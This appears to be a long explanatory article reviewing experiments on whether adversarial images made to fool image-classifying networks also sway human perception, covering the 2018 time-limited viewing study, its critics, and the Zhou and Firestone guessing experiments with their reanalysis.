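The smallest detail that survives the blur grows in proportion to θ, up to a maximum. The researchers took this rate of growth from measurements of the macaque visual system. In their set-up, the middle of each edge of the picture was about 7 degrees from the centre of gaze, and each corner was about 10 degrees from it. The gradient passes back through the blur to the pixels, so the attack favours changes that a person could see. Five of the ten networks had also been trained with the layer in place. The layer may not have mattered much, because Veerabadran and colleagues could not detect a reliably strong benefit from it in their later experiments.

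Finally, the researchers discarded every altered image that failed to fool all ten networks. They then tested the remaining images on two networks that the attack had not used, one standard and one adversarially trained. The ranges below cover the three pairs of classes (cat and dog, spider and snake, broccoli and cabbage).

| Held-out network | Correct on clean pictures | Correct with the perturbation upside down | Correct on adversarial pictures | Gave the target answer on adversarial pictures |
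|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet V2 50 | 96–99% | 85–93% | 9–13% | 57–87% |
| Inception V3, adversarially trained | 99–100% | 92–95% | 6–17% | 74–89% |

The lowest success rate, 57%, was for the standard network on vegetables. The network still gave the right answer for 13% of those pictures, so it must have given a third answer for the remaining 30% or so, an option the human participants didn't have.

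Participants saw unusually strong adversarial examples, which had already misled ten networks and usually misled two more. A typical perturbation made using a single network might affect people less, or not at all.

### What happened in a trial

Each participant sat 61 centimetres from a fast-refreshing screen in a dimly lit room and looked at a cross in the middle. After half a second to a second, a picture about 15 centimetres wide, spanning 14.2 degrees of the visual field, replaced the cross. The picture stayed for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions. Ten high-contrast random patterns followed as masks, each for 20 milliseconds. A separate test with a light sensor confirmed that the display times were accurate to within 4 milliseconds.

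Participants pressed one of two buttons with their right hand. They could answer from the moment the picture appeared until 2.2 or 2.5 seconds after the masks ended. If they pressed both buttons, only the first press counted. Each session used one pair of classes, so a participant might spend a whole session choosing between "spider" and "snake". Each person completed between 140 and 950 trials in total.

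The researchers varied which button stood for which class from session to session. An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Elsayed and colleagues asked whether this might have made people press the wrong button. According to the published version, the buttons had labels beside them, and participants began with practice trials that showed the pictures for longer and told them whether they were right. In any case, accidental presses should be about equally common for every kind of picture, so they would add errors in every condition without creating a difference between conditions.

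The participants came from the researchers' institute but did not work on any of the team's projects, according to Veerabadran and colleagues, who republished the data in 2023 as the first of their own experiments.

### Four kinds of picture

The experiment had four conditions, which the paper calls "image", "adv", "flip" and "false".

| Condition | What the participant saw | Size of the perturbation (L-infinity, 0 to 255 scale) | Was the right answer available? |
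|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | A photograph with no perturbation | None | Yes |
| Adversarial | For example, a cat with a perturbation towards "dog" | 32 | Yes |
| Flipped | The same cat with the same perturbation turned upside down | 32 | Yes |
| False | For example, an aeroplane with a perturbation towards "dog" or "cat" | 40 | No |

People's error rate on the clean pictures measures the effect of the short display alone. If they make more errors on the adversarial pictures, the perturbation caused the extra errors, but it may have done so only by making the pictures harder to see, as random noise would.

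The flipped pictures help to separate these possibilities. Turning the perturbation upside down on an unchanged photograph keeps the size of every change and nearly all the statistics of the pattern. But it almost removes the targeted effect on networks. The two held-out networks gave the target answer on at most 1.5% of flipped pictures. If people do worse on adversarial pictures than on flipped ones, the amount of added noise cannot be the reason, and how the pattern lines up with the photograph must matter. But Veerabadran and colleagues later raised the possibility that it matters because the pattern happens to hide important parts of the object.

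Errors alone cannot show that a perturbation pushes people towards its target. Participants had only two buttons, so anyone who got an adversarial cat wrong pressed "dog", whether they saw something like a dog or saw nothing clearly and guessed. Guesses are right half the time, so a perturbation that made an extra 12% of the pictures unrecognizable would raise the error rate by about 6 percentage points without making anything look like a dog.

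The false condition avoids this problem by offering no right answer, so perturbations that only spoiled the pictures would leave people matching the target 50% of the time. A preference for one button does not change that figure, because half of the pictures were aimed at each answer. For example, a participant who presses "dog" on 70% of the false trials, whatever the perturbation, matches the target on 70% of the pictures aimed at "dog" and 30% of those aimed at "cat", which averages to 50%. A rate above 50% means the answers depend on which perturbation the picture contains.

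The perturbations in this condition were somewhat larger, at 40, and a picture had to fool only seven of the ten networks.

### The choice between two wrong answers

In the false condition, participants chose the target more than half the time for all three pairs, and each difference was statistically significant. The effect was largest for spider and snake, smaller for cat and dog, and smallest for broccoli and cabbage. Elsayed and colleagues plotted the rates but didn't print the numbers.

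This result is the experiment's best evidence that people can pick up information about the target from the perturbations. Noise or poor visibility could make participants less certain about the aeroplane, but neither would shift their answers towards "dog" when the perturbation was aimed at "dog" and towards "cat" when it was aimed at "cat".

The response times fit this result, since participants answered faster on average for the pairs with a stronger bias. They were fastest for spider and snake and slowest for the vegetables. The paper reports a correlation of −1 between response time and bias, but this is based on only three pairs. Three pairs can be ranked in six ways, so a perfectly reversed ranking would occur by chance one time in six.

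The researchers divided the trials into thirds by response time and found a significant bias towards the target among the quick answers but not among the slow ones. They took quick answers as a sign of confidence and suggested that people were more confident when the perturbation influenced them more. But they did not ask participants how confident they were, and people may also answer quickly because they are less careful.

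### Mistakes when the right answer was available

For all three pairs, participants were less accurate on average with adversarial pictures than with either clean or flipped ones. Elsayed and colleagues also counted how many individuals showed this pattern.

| Pair | Participants | Less accurate on adversarial than on clean pictures | Less accurate on adversarial than on flipped pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
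| Cat and dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider and snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

The comparison with flipped pictures is the stricter test, and about a third of participants did not follow the pattern. If each participant had been equally likely to go either way, at least 22 of 35 would follow it about 9% of the time, at least 16 of 24 about 8% of the time, and at least 23 of 32 about 1% of the time, so only the last count, for vegetables, is convincing by itself.

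In a count like this, a one-point difference carries the same weight as a twenty-point difference. Chance can also easily distort the count when people complete few trials. If a participant sees 35 pictures in each condition and gets about 80% right, the difference between two conditions would typically vary by about 10 percentage points by chance. A real effect of 5 or 6 points would therefore often be reversed in one person's results.

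Comparing averages uses more of the information. The difference between adversarial and flipped pictures was significant for the cat and dog pair and the vegetable pair (p < 0.001 for both). It was borderline for spider and snake (p = 0.05), although that pair had shown the strongest bias in the false condition. The spider and snake pair also had the fewest participants, which makes an effect harder to establish, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

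Participants took longer on average over adversarial pictures than over clean or flipped ones, the reverse of the pattern in the false condition, though the difference was significant in only two comparisons. The researchers suggest that an adversarial picture of a cat contains evidence for both answers, and the conflict slows people down. A picture of an aeroplane has no cat or dog features of its own to compete with the perturbation. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results and did not test it separately.

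### How large the effect was

The 2018 paper shows average accuracy only in charts, so later descriptions vary. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) puts the fall in accuracy at about 10%. The 2023 article by Veerabadran and colleagues is a better source, since it reports the statistics and several of its authors ran the original experiment. They found that the average error rate across all three pairs was 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) on adversarial pictures than on pictures with the same pattern flipped upside down.

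The analysis used 91 scores: 35 for cat and dog, 24 for spider and snake, and 32 for broccoli and cabbage. But these scores came from 38 people, many of whom took part in more than one group. Someone unusually sensitive to perturbations of cats may also be sensitive to perturbations of spiders, so the scores contain less independent evidence than if each had come from a different person.

The reported t statistic, which is the average difference divided by its standard error, was 4.46. In the worst case, each person's scores would all rise and fall together, leaving in effect only about 38 independent observations. By a rough calculation, the t statistic would then fall to a little under 3. Values above about 2 usually count as significant, so the overall effect would still be significant, but its margin of error would be wider than the published one.

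The adversarial pictures affected people far less than they affected networks. The same kind of picture cut the accuracy of the two held-out networks from at least 96% to at most 17%. In the 2018 slides, Elsayed and colleagues concluded that people are much more robust than the models, even when people have very little time. In a recorded talk, *Adversarial examples for humans*, Elsayed (2021) made the same point and added that a perturbation of less than 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, a quarter of the size used in the experiment, is usually enough to fool a network.

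### Two pictures that fooled people

The researchers also reported participants' answers for a few individual pictures. Two of the seven people who saw the clean version of a dog photograph called it a cat, as did one of the six who saw the flipped version and all seven who saw the adversarial version. One of the four people who saw the clean version of a spider photograph called it a snake, compared with four of the six who saw the adversarial version.

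These striking examples provide little evidence of how often such errors occur. The researchers chose them because people frequently got them wrong. In an experiment with many pictures and only a handful of viewers for each, a few pictures will produce extreme results by chance. The average effect of 4 to 9 points is a much better guide to what happens with a typical picture.

### How the perturbations may work

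Elsayed and colleagues looked through the altered pictures and described four kinds of change that seemed to recur, but they did not run controlled experiments on why the perturbations worked.

- Some perturbations broke up the edges of an object, often with ripples running across the edge.
- Some strengthened edges, by raising the contrast or by creating a boundary between two textures.
- Some changed the texture of a surface.
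- Some made use of dark areas, where a small change in pixel values is easier to see. A change of 32 almost doubles a pixel value of 40 but adds only 16% to a value of 200.

An early version of the paper includes a sensible warning about this list, that people should be careful about relying on their own perception to explain pictures designed to mislead it.

Menn and colleagues later found more systematic evidence that attacks on many networks bring out features people can recognize. For each of 200 photographs, they averaged the perturbations from 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph for each network. They showed people the averaged perturbation alone, rescaled to make it easier to see. Participants chose from 20 categories and correctly named the object in the original photograph 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. A network not used in the attack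 was correct 56% of the time, but only 5.5% when the perturbations came from a single network.

However, these perturbations were untargeted, and most of them worked by fading the object in the image. In a photograph of a shark, for example, the added pattern resembled a negative of the shark and reduced the contrast of its outline. That could make people more likely to miss the shark, but would not make them see a particular other animal. Menn and colleagues report that targeted attacks, the kind used in 2018, more often add features of the target class. Both fading and adding features could raise the error rate in the adversarial condition. But fading doesn't easily explain the bias in the false condition, because the aeroplane had no cat or dog features to remove.

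### What happened when people could look for longer

After the experiment, the researchers emailed a survey about the adversarial spider to 13 people, who could look at the picture for as long as they liked. None of them called it a snake, whereas four of the six people who saw it briefly had. In the slides, Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the effect "mostly vanishes" with long viewing.

The survey supports that conclusion for only one picture, and the 13 people viewed it under different conditions from those in the laboratory. When Veerabadran and colleagues later ran an untimed version with cats and dogs, people still made slightly more mistakes on the adversarial pictures than on the controls.

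The experiment also cannot show how quickly the effect fades. A reviewer asked about longer and shorter time limits, but the laboratory sessions used only 63 and 71 milliseconds. The effect might disappear by 100 milliseconds or last for half a second.

Elsayed and colleagues offered two explanations for why people resist the perturbations when they have more time. They considered it likely that the extra time allows feedback within the visual system, as well as deliberate thought, to correct a first impression. If so, engineers might make networks more robust by adding feedback connections.

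The other possibility is that the attack targeted the wrong kind of network. All ten networks were feedforward, so the perturbations could exploit only the weaknesses of feedforward processing. Perturbations made by attacking more brain-like networks might still influence people after a longer look. If so, feedback would protect people only from adversarial examples made using networks that lack feedback.

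## Does the 2018 result show that people were fooled?

Elsayed and colleagues narrowed their claim within three months. Their paper appeared in February 2018 as *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, and they described its pictures as the first adversarial examples designed to fool humans. In May, they changed the title to refer to "Time-Limited Humans", which was more accurate because the evidence had always come from hurried viewers. When Veerabadran and colleagues republished the data in 2023, their title claimed only that such manipulations "influence" human perception.

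Fooling people is different from influencing their answers. In the ordinary sense, a perturbation fools someone if it makes them mistake a cat for a dog. It can influence answers without doing so, for example by swaying the guesses of people who didn't see the animal clearly. The 2018 experiment recorded button presses, which are the same in both cases.

A conference reviewer of the paper by Elsayed and colleagues was not satisfied even with the narrower title, objecting that the results depended on the "strong assumption of time-limited human", whereas people generally see the world without a time limit.

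### The crocodile conjecture

Felix Wichmann and Robert Geirhos made the most detailed case against the word "fooled" in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, where they reject human adversarial vulnerability as a myth. They begin with the definition that researchers apply to networks. Let i be an image with the correct label l, f the classifier and δ the perturbation. The classifier must get the clean image right, so f(i) = l. The altered image i + δ is an untargeted adversarial example if

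f(i + δ) ≠ l and ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

For a targeted attack, the first condition becomes f(i + δ) = t, where t is the target class. The letter p stands for the norm used to measure the change.

Wichmann and Geirhos then replace f with a person. Their "crocodile conjecture" is that no perturbation of the banana photograph with an L-infinity norm of at most 0.01 on the 0 to 1 scale (about 2.5 on the 0 to 255 scale) will make people see a crocodile. Within that limit, they could also make a standard network classify the bananas as a baseball or a power drill.

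They expect people to resist tiny changes to an image because people recognise objects mainly by shape, which such changes cannot alter much. In one of their earlier experiments, participants saw pictures combining the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People answered almost entirely by shape, while networks trained on ImageNet had a strong bias towards texture.

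An attacker can weaken an edge by darkening its bright side and brightening its dark side. If each pixel can change by at most 2.5 levels, the edge loses at most 5 levels of contrast, which would erase only very faint outlines. With a limit of 32, as in the 2018 experiment, it can lose 64. The conjecture could therefore be true even if the larger perturbations did alter the features that people rely on.

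Wichmann and Geirhos also distinguish adversarial examples from other pictures that people get wrong. They criticise the name of "Natural Adversarial Examples", a popular collection of difficult but unaltered photographs, because hard images are a normal part of perception. They class the rabbit-duck drawing as ambiguous, along with the 2018 paper's picture of a cat that also resembles a dog. Visual illusions such as the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to switch its orientation, work only with one particular arrangement of lines, whereas an attack on a network can start from almost any picture. If adversarial examples for people were found, Wichmann and Geirhos would accept that these might be a new type of illusion.

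This generality is not part of the formula, which a single picture can satisfy. They add it when they ask whether people are susceptible. If a perturbation of 0.01 could change what most viewers saw in one photograph out of ten, people would have adversarial examples according to the formula, but they would not be vulnerable in the way that networks are.

Wichmann and Geirhos propose a more specific test, in which participants choose between "banana" and "crocodile" after seeing a picture in central vision for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds. They write that they "would love to be proven wrong", but do not say how often participants must answer "crocodile" for that to happen. The formula assumes that f gives one fixed answer to each picture, but Wichmann and Geirhos acknowledge that human answers vary from one viewing to the next. If "crocodile" answers rose from 0 to 3% over thousands of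 trials, the perturbation would have had a real effect, but participants would still have seen a banana in nearly every trial.

### Objections to the 2018 design

Wichmann and Geirhos accept that the 2018 perturbations influenced people's answers "to a certain degree" and were more than arbitrary noise to human viewers. They also call the design choices sensible for studying small effects under extreme conditions. But they object to the common reading of the study as proof that people have adversarial examples.

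One of their objections is that participants were only about 75% accurate to begin with, when guessing would give 50%. They do not object to short displays as such, since they showed pictures for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, in their own comparisons of people and networks. But at 75% accuracy, many of the answers could be guesses. Suppose people either recognise the animal or guess. To score 75%, they must recognise it on half the trials and guess on the other half, getting half of those right. Now suppose the perturbation has no effect when they recognise the animal, but raises the share of guesses that go to the target from 50% to 62%. The error rate would rise from 25% to 31% without anyone mistaking a cat for a dog, and that rise is about the size of the effect in the experiment.

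This all-or-nothing account is probably too simple, because viewers often have partial information. If people take longer when they guess, the bias among quick answers in the false condition, where neither answer was right, is also some evidence against it. But error rates alone cannot rule it out.

The low baseline also limits what we can conclude from the result about clear pictures. In the equal-noise model from signal detection theory, a fall from 75% to 69% correct means the average evidence for the right answer dropped by about 0.18 standard deviations of the noise. The same drop would add only about one error per thousand on pictures that people get right 99.9% of the time.

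Another objection is that the experiment paired only related classes: cat and dog, spider and snake, and broccoli and cabbage. A perturbation too weak to make people mistake bananas for a crocodile might still make them mistake a glimpsed cat for a dog. The result therefore does not support a claim about arbitrary pairs of classes.

The critical reviewer of the paper by Elsayed and colleagues went further and suggested that the bias itself might arise because cats and dogs look alike at a glance. This is not convincing. Resemblance would cause as many mistakes on the flipped pictures, where the same perturbation was upside down, as on the adversarial ones, since both showed the same animals. In the false condition, the pictures came from other classes, such as aeroplanes. Resemblance between the two options would make that choice harder without favouring the target, yet the perturbation still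 swayed answers. The bias was also largest for spiders and snakes, which do not look much alike.

Wichmann and Geirhos also point out that the pictures were 14.2 degrees wide and extended into peripheral vision. The fovea, where people see fine detail, covers about 2 degrees, or less than 2% of the area of such a picture. Participants had little time to move their eyes, so they saw most of the picture in less detail than if they had looked around. This is a good reason not to generalise the result to ordinary viewing, but picture size does not explain the difference between conditions, because all the pictures were the same size. Taken literally, the proposed test is also unlike ordinary viewing, because a picture would have to be about 2 centimetres wide to fit within 2 degrees at the distance used in the experiment.

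Their remaining objection is to the size of the perturbations, which they call intermediate. The limit of 32 was about 12.5 times larger than the one in the crocodile conjecture. The objection is partly about definition, since the formula leaves ε open and a larger limit would include the 2018 pictures. But size also affects how to interpret the data, because a large perturbation can hide parts of the object.

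### What the perturbation may have hidden

Veerabadran and colleagues, several of whom had run the original experiment, raised this possibility. A perturbation that followed the picture pixel by pixel might have covered details that distinguish a cat from a dog, such as the shape of the muzzle. The same pattern turned upside down would fall elsewhere and might leave those details visible. People would then make more mistakes on adversarial pictures than on those with the flipped pattern, even if nothing in the adversarial pictures looked like a dog.

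Participants could not report a third object, so a wrong answer might also mean only that the altered picture looked less like a cat. The researchers raised both concerns about the trials where the right answer was available. The false condition helps address both concerns, because neither answer was right and hiding parts of an aeroplane should not favour "dog" over "cat".

The two comparisons exclude different explanations.

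| Possible effect of the perturbation | Could it cause more errors than the flipped version? | Could it favour the target in the false condition? |
|---|---|---|
| It adds noise | No | No |
| It hides telling details of the object | Yes | No |
| The pattern itself resembles the target | Only if it is harder to recognise upside down | Yes |
| It combines with features of the picture to suggest the target | Yes | Yes |

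The last explanation is the simplest because it accounts for both results. But the perturbation could also have had two separate effects, hiding details of the cats and adding a dog-like texture to the aeroplanes. The researchers did not include flipped versions of the false pictures, which could have shown whether the position of the pattern mattered there too.

The results for the three pairs are weak evidence that more than one effect was involved. The spider and snake pair had the strongest bias but the least certain rise in errors, which probably would not have happened if a single effect had caused both the bias and the extra errors. However, three pairs are too few to settle this, and the false pictures had slightly larger perturbations.

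Veerabadran and colleagues reported an online version of the cat and dog task in which 50 people had no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% on the adversarial pictures and 8.9% on the controls. The difference of 4.6 percentage points was statistically significant, with a lower confidence limit of about 2 points. Extra time can correct a hasty first impression but can't restore details missing from the picture. The researchers concluded that hidden details might explain some of the original effect.

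The effect without a time limit, 4.6 points, was not much smaller than the original one, which was 4 to 9 points across the three pairs. If hidden details caused all 4.6 points and had the same effect on hurried viewers, they would account for about 70% of an effect of 6.5 points, the middle of the original range. This estimate is rough because the two experiments had different participants and the online one used only one pair of classes.

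The online experiment does not show that details were hidden. A dog-like feature would also stay in the picture however long people looked, and could keep swaying them. Because "cat" and "dog" were again the only answers, a mistake caused by a hidden muzzle would look the same as one caused by an added dog-like feature. The 8.9% error rate on the controls is also high for people with unlimited time to tell cats from dogs. Some may have answered carelessly, but this should have added errors to both kinds of picture without creating a difference between them.

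Bartoldson and colleagues' study of small colour photographs, in which people also had no stated time limit, provides other evidence that attacks can hide objects. One comment after the study described the attack as "blurring part of the object/class into the background".

A better test would be to perturb the cat picture towards a third class, such as a truck, and still ask whether it shows a cat or a dog. The perturbation would be equally large and still follow the picture pixel by pixel. If these pictures caused as many mistakes as the ones aimed at "dog", hidden details would be the better explanation. If they caused fewer, the target would matter even when the right answer was available. Veerabadran and colleagues later used a related design, comparing perturbations of the same picture towards two different classes.

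Whether people were "fooled" depends on why they made mistakes. Someone who misreads a word because of an ink blot does so mainly because information is missing, while someone who reads a different word because a few added strokes have changed its letters has been misled in a more specific way. The paper's title suggests that people were misled in this second way, but the rise in errors could have come from either kind of mistake.

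### Can people be swayed without being fooled?

The bias in the false condition is the experiment's best evidence that the perturbations had a targeted influence, because poor visibility alone would not favour the target. But a wrong answer in that condition does not show that anyone was mistaken about the picture. A participant who recognised the aeroplane still had to press one of the two buttons, and might have chosen the animal that the picture's texture faintly suggested. Mistakes were possible when the picture showed a cat and "cat" was an available answer, but it is less clear what caused them.

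*Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) describes the team's later experiments, in which participants compared two altered versions of a picture, for example of a vase, and chose which looked more like a cat. They typically felt that their choice was arbitrary, yet they picked the version aimed at "cat" more than half the time. Elsayed and Mozer say that people still see the original object clearly in such pictures, and that human judgments are "systematically influenced". These participants could look for as long as they liked, so their experience may differ from that of people who saw a picture for only 63 or 71 milliseconds. But the experiments show that a bias in people's choices is not enough to conclude that they saw the wrong object.

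In 2018, the researchers could have learned more by asking participants to name what they had seen, or by offering "neither" and "not sure" as answers. If all seven people who called one altered image of a dog a cat had said "cat" without being prompted, that would have been much better evidence of a false impression. Asking participants to rate their confidence after each answer would also have helped separate guesses from firm mistakes.

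The error rates support a modest use of the word "fooled". An increase of 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped versions is roughly one additional mistake for every 11 to 25 adversarial pictures. On those trials, the perturbation led someone to answer wrongly when they would otherwise probably have been right. Nobody can tell which trials these were, because people made many mistakes anyway. For example, if the error rate were 25% with the flipped perturbation and 31% with the adversarial one, only about a fifth of the mistakes on adversarial pictures would be additional.

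Wichmann and Geirhos worry mainly about a further inference, that networks and human vision must be deeply similar because both have adversarial examples. The 2018 team had at first described remarkable similarities between how the two fail. Wichmann and Geirhos conclude instead that the vulnerability of networks reveals a substantial difference, because nobody has found the same vulnerability in people.

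The data support part of each view. Perturbations computed for networks pushed people's answers in the same direction, so human vision probably responds to some of the same features. But the same pictures misled networks far more often than people, even though the people saw them only briefly.

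## Is guessing a machine's error the same as being fooled?

In the 2018 experiment, participants chose the answer they thought fitted a briefly shown picture. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) instead told people that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, and asked them to guess those answers. On average, people did better than chance with every kind of picture. But people can predict a mistake without making it, as a teacher does when she expects a pupil to add the denominators of two fractions.

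### The guessing experiments

Zhou and Firestone used pictures that other researchers had made to fool networks, without human viewers in mind. Four of the eight experiments used 48 abstract patterns that AlexNet labelled as objects such as "bagel" or "pinwheel". These patterns came from an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies images and keeps the most successful. The other four experiments used images that looked like television static, altered handwritten digits, photographs with a small altered patch in one corner, and computer-rendered 3D objects with altered surfaces, such as an orange that a network labelled a power drill.

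A separate group of 200 people took part online in each experiment, except the one with 3D objects, which had 400. Zhou and Firestone counted a participant or an image as above chance if the score was even slightly higher than guessing would give. They reported average agreement with the network only for the first experiment. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers calculated the other averages from the published data.

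| Pictures | Answers offered | Average agreement (chance) | Participants above chance | Images above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 patterns | Network's label or a random one | 74% (50%) | 98% | 94% |
| Same patterns | Network's first or second choice | 62% (50%) | 91% | 71% |
| Same patterns | All 48 labels | 10% (2%) | 88% | 79% |
| Same patterns, asked "What is this?" | All 48 labels | 10% (2%) | 90% | 81% |
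| 8 static images | Which image fits a given label | 29% (12.5%) | 81% | 100% |
| 100 altered digits | The nine other digits | 16% (11%) | 89% | 73% |
| 22 photographs with a patch | Network's label or a random one | 73% (50%) | 87% | 100% |
| 106 3D objects | Network's label or a random one | 60% (50%) | 83% | 78% |

People might prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" for a golden blob just because bagels are golden, so in their second experiment Zhou and Firestone used the network's second choice as the alternative, which for this blob was "pretzel". People agreed with the network less often than before but still more often than chance, and Zhou and Firestone concluded that people can pick up subtler features than colour.

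### Why a correct guess is not a misperception

The difference is clearest with the digits. Suppose an attacker has altered a 4 so that a network labels it "7". Zhou and Firestone asked participants which digit they would pick if they could not give their first impression, so participants could not answer "4". Someone who saw a 4, noticed the stray pixels and answered "7" did not misread the picture. The researchers who created these digits had found that people still gave the original labels.

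The same applies to the photographs. In one, a network labelled a subway train "milk can" because of the patch in the corner. The attack's designers noticed that their patches sometimes look like miniature versions of the target. A viewer can correctly see both a train and something like a tiny milk can in the corner.

The patterns are a less clear case, because they show no real object that people could misidentify. If a pattern looks like a chain-link fence, "chain-link fence" is a fair description, and people who agree with the network have not shared an error. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, a blog post based on the published data, makes this objection. The more a picture resembles the network's label, the less useful it is for testing whether people make the same mistakes as networks.

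Zhou and Firestone accept much of this. They doubt that participants truly recognised most of the images, and they distinguish looking like something from looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. They add that a network cannot express this distinction because it must choose from its list of labels even when none fits. The network, like the participants, may therefore have only been picking the best available label.

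That is a reasonable point about the format of the answers, but it doesn't explain why AlexNet classified many of these patterns with over 99% confidence. Zhou and Firestone's partial reply is that softmax, the network's last step, converts raw scores into probabilities and can turn a modest lead into near-certainty. If researchers treated participants' choices as votes and put them through a similar step, the crowd might look very confident too. But this would compare the network with a whole crowd rather than with what any one person saw.

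One experiment left the machine out of the instructions and asked "What is this?", but participants still had to pick one of the 48 labels. Average agreement with the machine was 10%, the same as when participants guessed the machine's answer. This could mean that people's own classifications overlap with the network's, or that people treated both questions as asking which label fitted best. *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that people tend to assume an AI's decision process mirrors their own, which would make it hard to separate the two questions by wording alone.

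In *When will AI misclassify?*, Nartker, Zhou and Firestone (2023) ran five experiments on whether ordinary people can predict when and how machines will misclassify unaltered photographs. Since nobody has changed these pictures to mislead the viewer, a correct prediction would be a judgment about the machine. Networks can learn to make such predictions too. *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots* describes a "mentor" network trained to predict another network's errors, including those on adversarial images.

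### How much did people agree with the networks?

In the last two columns of the table, "98% of participants" means that 98% of people chose the network's label more than half the time. On average, participants chose it 74% of the time, so the 98% is not the share of people who chose it for a typical picture.

Dujmović and colleagues show how misleading the count can be when there are 48 labels. A person guessing at random would match the network on one pattern out of 48 on average. The method counted everyone with two or more matches, and half of those with exactly one, as agreeing with the network. Random guessing would therefore have led it to count about 45% of participants as agreeing. Of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels, none matched the network on half or more of the patterns.

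*An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* applies a stricter test, counting only people who scored too high to have plausibly been guessing. They made up 81% of participants in the first experiment, 31% in the second and 8% for the static images. This test is hard to pass when people answer few questions. With eight static images, a participant had to match the network five times. Participants matched it 29% of the time on average, against 12.5% for guessing, which is better evidence of a modest effect.

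The post also reports that a great many answers to the altered digits were "8". If the attacks targeted every digit equally often, a participant who habitually answered "8" would score close to chance, so the habit can't explain the small excess over chance. It does suggest that people could make little sense of the alterations.

Agreement also varied widely between pictures. When people chose from 48 labels in answer to "What is this?", the network's label was the most popular choice for about a fifth of the patterns. Dujmović and colleagues found that a majority chose it for only one pattern, the chain-link fence. For 21 of the 48 patterns, agreement was not reliably above chance. But when people instead guessed the machine's answer, its label was among their five most popular choices for 63% of the patterns, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

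### The wrong answers on offer

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using simple features to rule out labels that did not fit. For example, one pattern that AlexNet labelled "volcano" contains a bright orange curve. A random alternative such as "computer keyboard" is easy to rule out, so the researchers instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which could all go with a glowing curve.

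Two hundred people labelled ten of the patterns, choosing from four labels for each, so guessing would give 25% agreement with the network. With random alternatives, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. With the competing alternatives, agreement fell to 28.5%, which is still significantly above chance, but only just.

Some arithmetic shows how much ruling out labels could explain. Suppose viewers never recognise an object, but discard labels that clash with an obvious feature and guess among the rest. They never discard the network's label, and they discard each random alternative half the time, a rate chosen here to fit the experiment with two labels. When all the alternatives share the feature, viewers discard none of them.

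| Labels offered | Agreement if people only rule out labels | Agreement observed |
|---|---|---|
| Two, random alternative | 75% | 74% |
| Four, random alternatives | 47% | 50% |
| Four, competing alternatives | 25% | 28.5% |
| All 48 | 4% | 10% |

This crude model comes close to the results for two and four labels. With 48 labels, it predicts less than half of the observed agreement, so people must have got more from at least some of the patterns than it assumes, such as the chain-link fence.

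This experiment also has a weakness, because the researchers chose the competing labels by eye and so could pick ones that would appeal to other people too. The result shows that people could not single out the network's label among plausible alternatives. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledged during peer review that it does not establish what people would do with all thousand labels.

### Other pictures and other attacks

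If people and networks represented penguins similarly, people should recognise most of the patterns that networks label "penguin". Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five patterns available for each category looked most and least like it, then showed the chosen patterns to 200 others. Agreement with the network was well above 25% for the best patterns and significantly below 25% for the worst, although the network was equally confident about both. Agreement therefore depended on the particular picture and not just on the category.

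Agreement also depended on the kind of image. People had ten labels to choose from, so random guessing would give 10% agreement. For images made to fool networks trained on ImageNet, agreement averaged about 26%. For images made to fool networks trained on handwritten digits, Dujmović and colleagues report 13.5% for regular patterns and 10.4% for static. People again favoured certain answers, especially "0" and "1".

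The researchers then made static images of their own by applying the repeated gradient method to random pixels until a network was more than 99% confident that the image belonged to the target category. Participants saw three of these images and tried to pick the one that matched a given category. They did no better than chance overall, and they did not do significantly better than chance on any single image.

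The last experiment by Dujmović and colleagues is the most relevant to transfer. Zhou and Firestone had conjectured that people will tend to see a resemblance to the target when an attack is visible, robust and transferable, and fools a network that recognises ordinary images as well as people do. Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 patterns to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. When the alternative labels were random, people agreed with the networks well above the 25% chance level. When the alternatives were competing labels, based partly on names that other people had given the patterns, agreement fell below 25%.

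One of the researchers had first removed any patterns that simply depicted their category. Removing them lowers agreement, but is justified if the aim is to study shared mistakes. The result fits a weak version of the conjecture, that people find the target label a better description than a random one, but counts against a stronger version, that they find it the best description.

People in this experiment agreed more with one another than with the networks, as they did in Reznik and colleagues' study. They evidently find something in such pictures, but often not what the networks respond to.

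### What each side was claiming

Firestone reviewed the paper by Dujmović and colleagues for *eLife*, which published the exchange. One reviewer, evidently Firestone, argued that the 2019 paper had a modest aim. The creators of the patterns had called some of their images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", and agreement above chance was enough to show that this was not true as a rule. The reviewer compared this description to calling a diet totally ineffective, which would be wrong if 95% of dieters lost some weight, even if nobody lost much.

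Dujmović and colleagues replied that the images' creators had said only that producing unrecognisable images was possible, and had noted that some were recognisable. They also pointed to broader statements in the 2019 paper, whose abstract describes human and machine classification of these images as "robustly related". They were asking whether people and networks categorise objects in similar ways, and the size of the agreement matters for that question.

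Each side is right about the question it chose. When choosing between two labels, people picked the machine's label 74% of the time on average, so the patterns do mean something to them. This is weak evidence that people and machines recognize objects similarly, since people could get the same score by ruling out poor alternatives. The two sides disagree about the second experiment, which Zhou and Firestone took as evidence of "deeper features". Dujmović and colleagues object that when a network assigns over 99% confidence to its first choice, its second choice need not be a serious alternative for people. This objection seems correct, and their results with competing labels support it.

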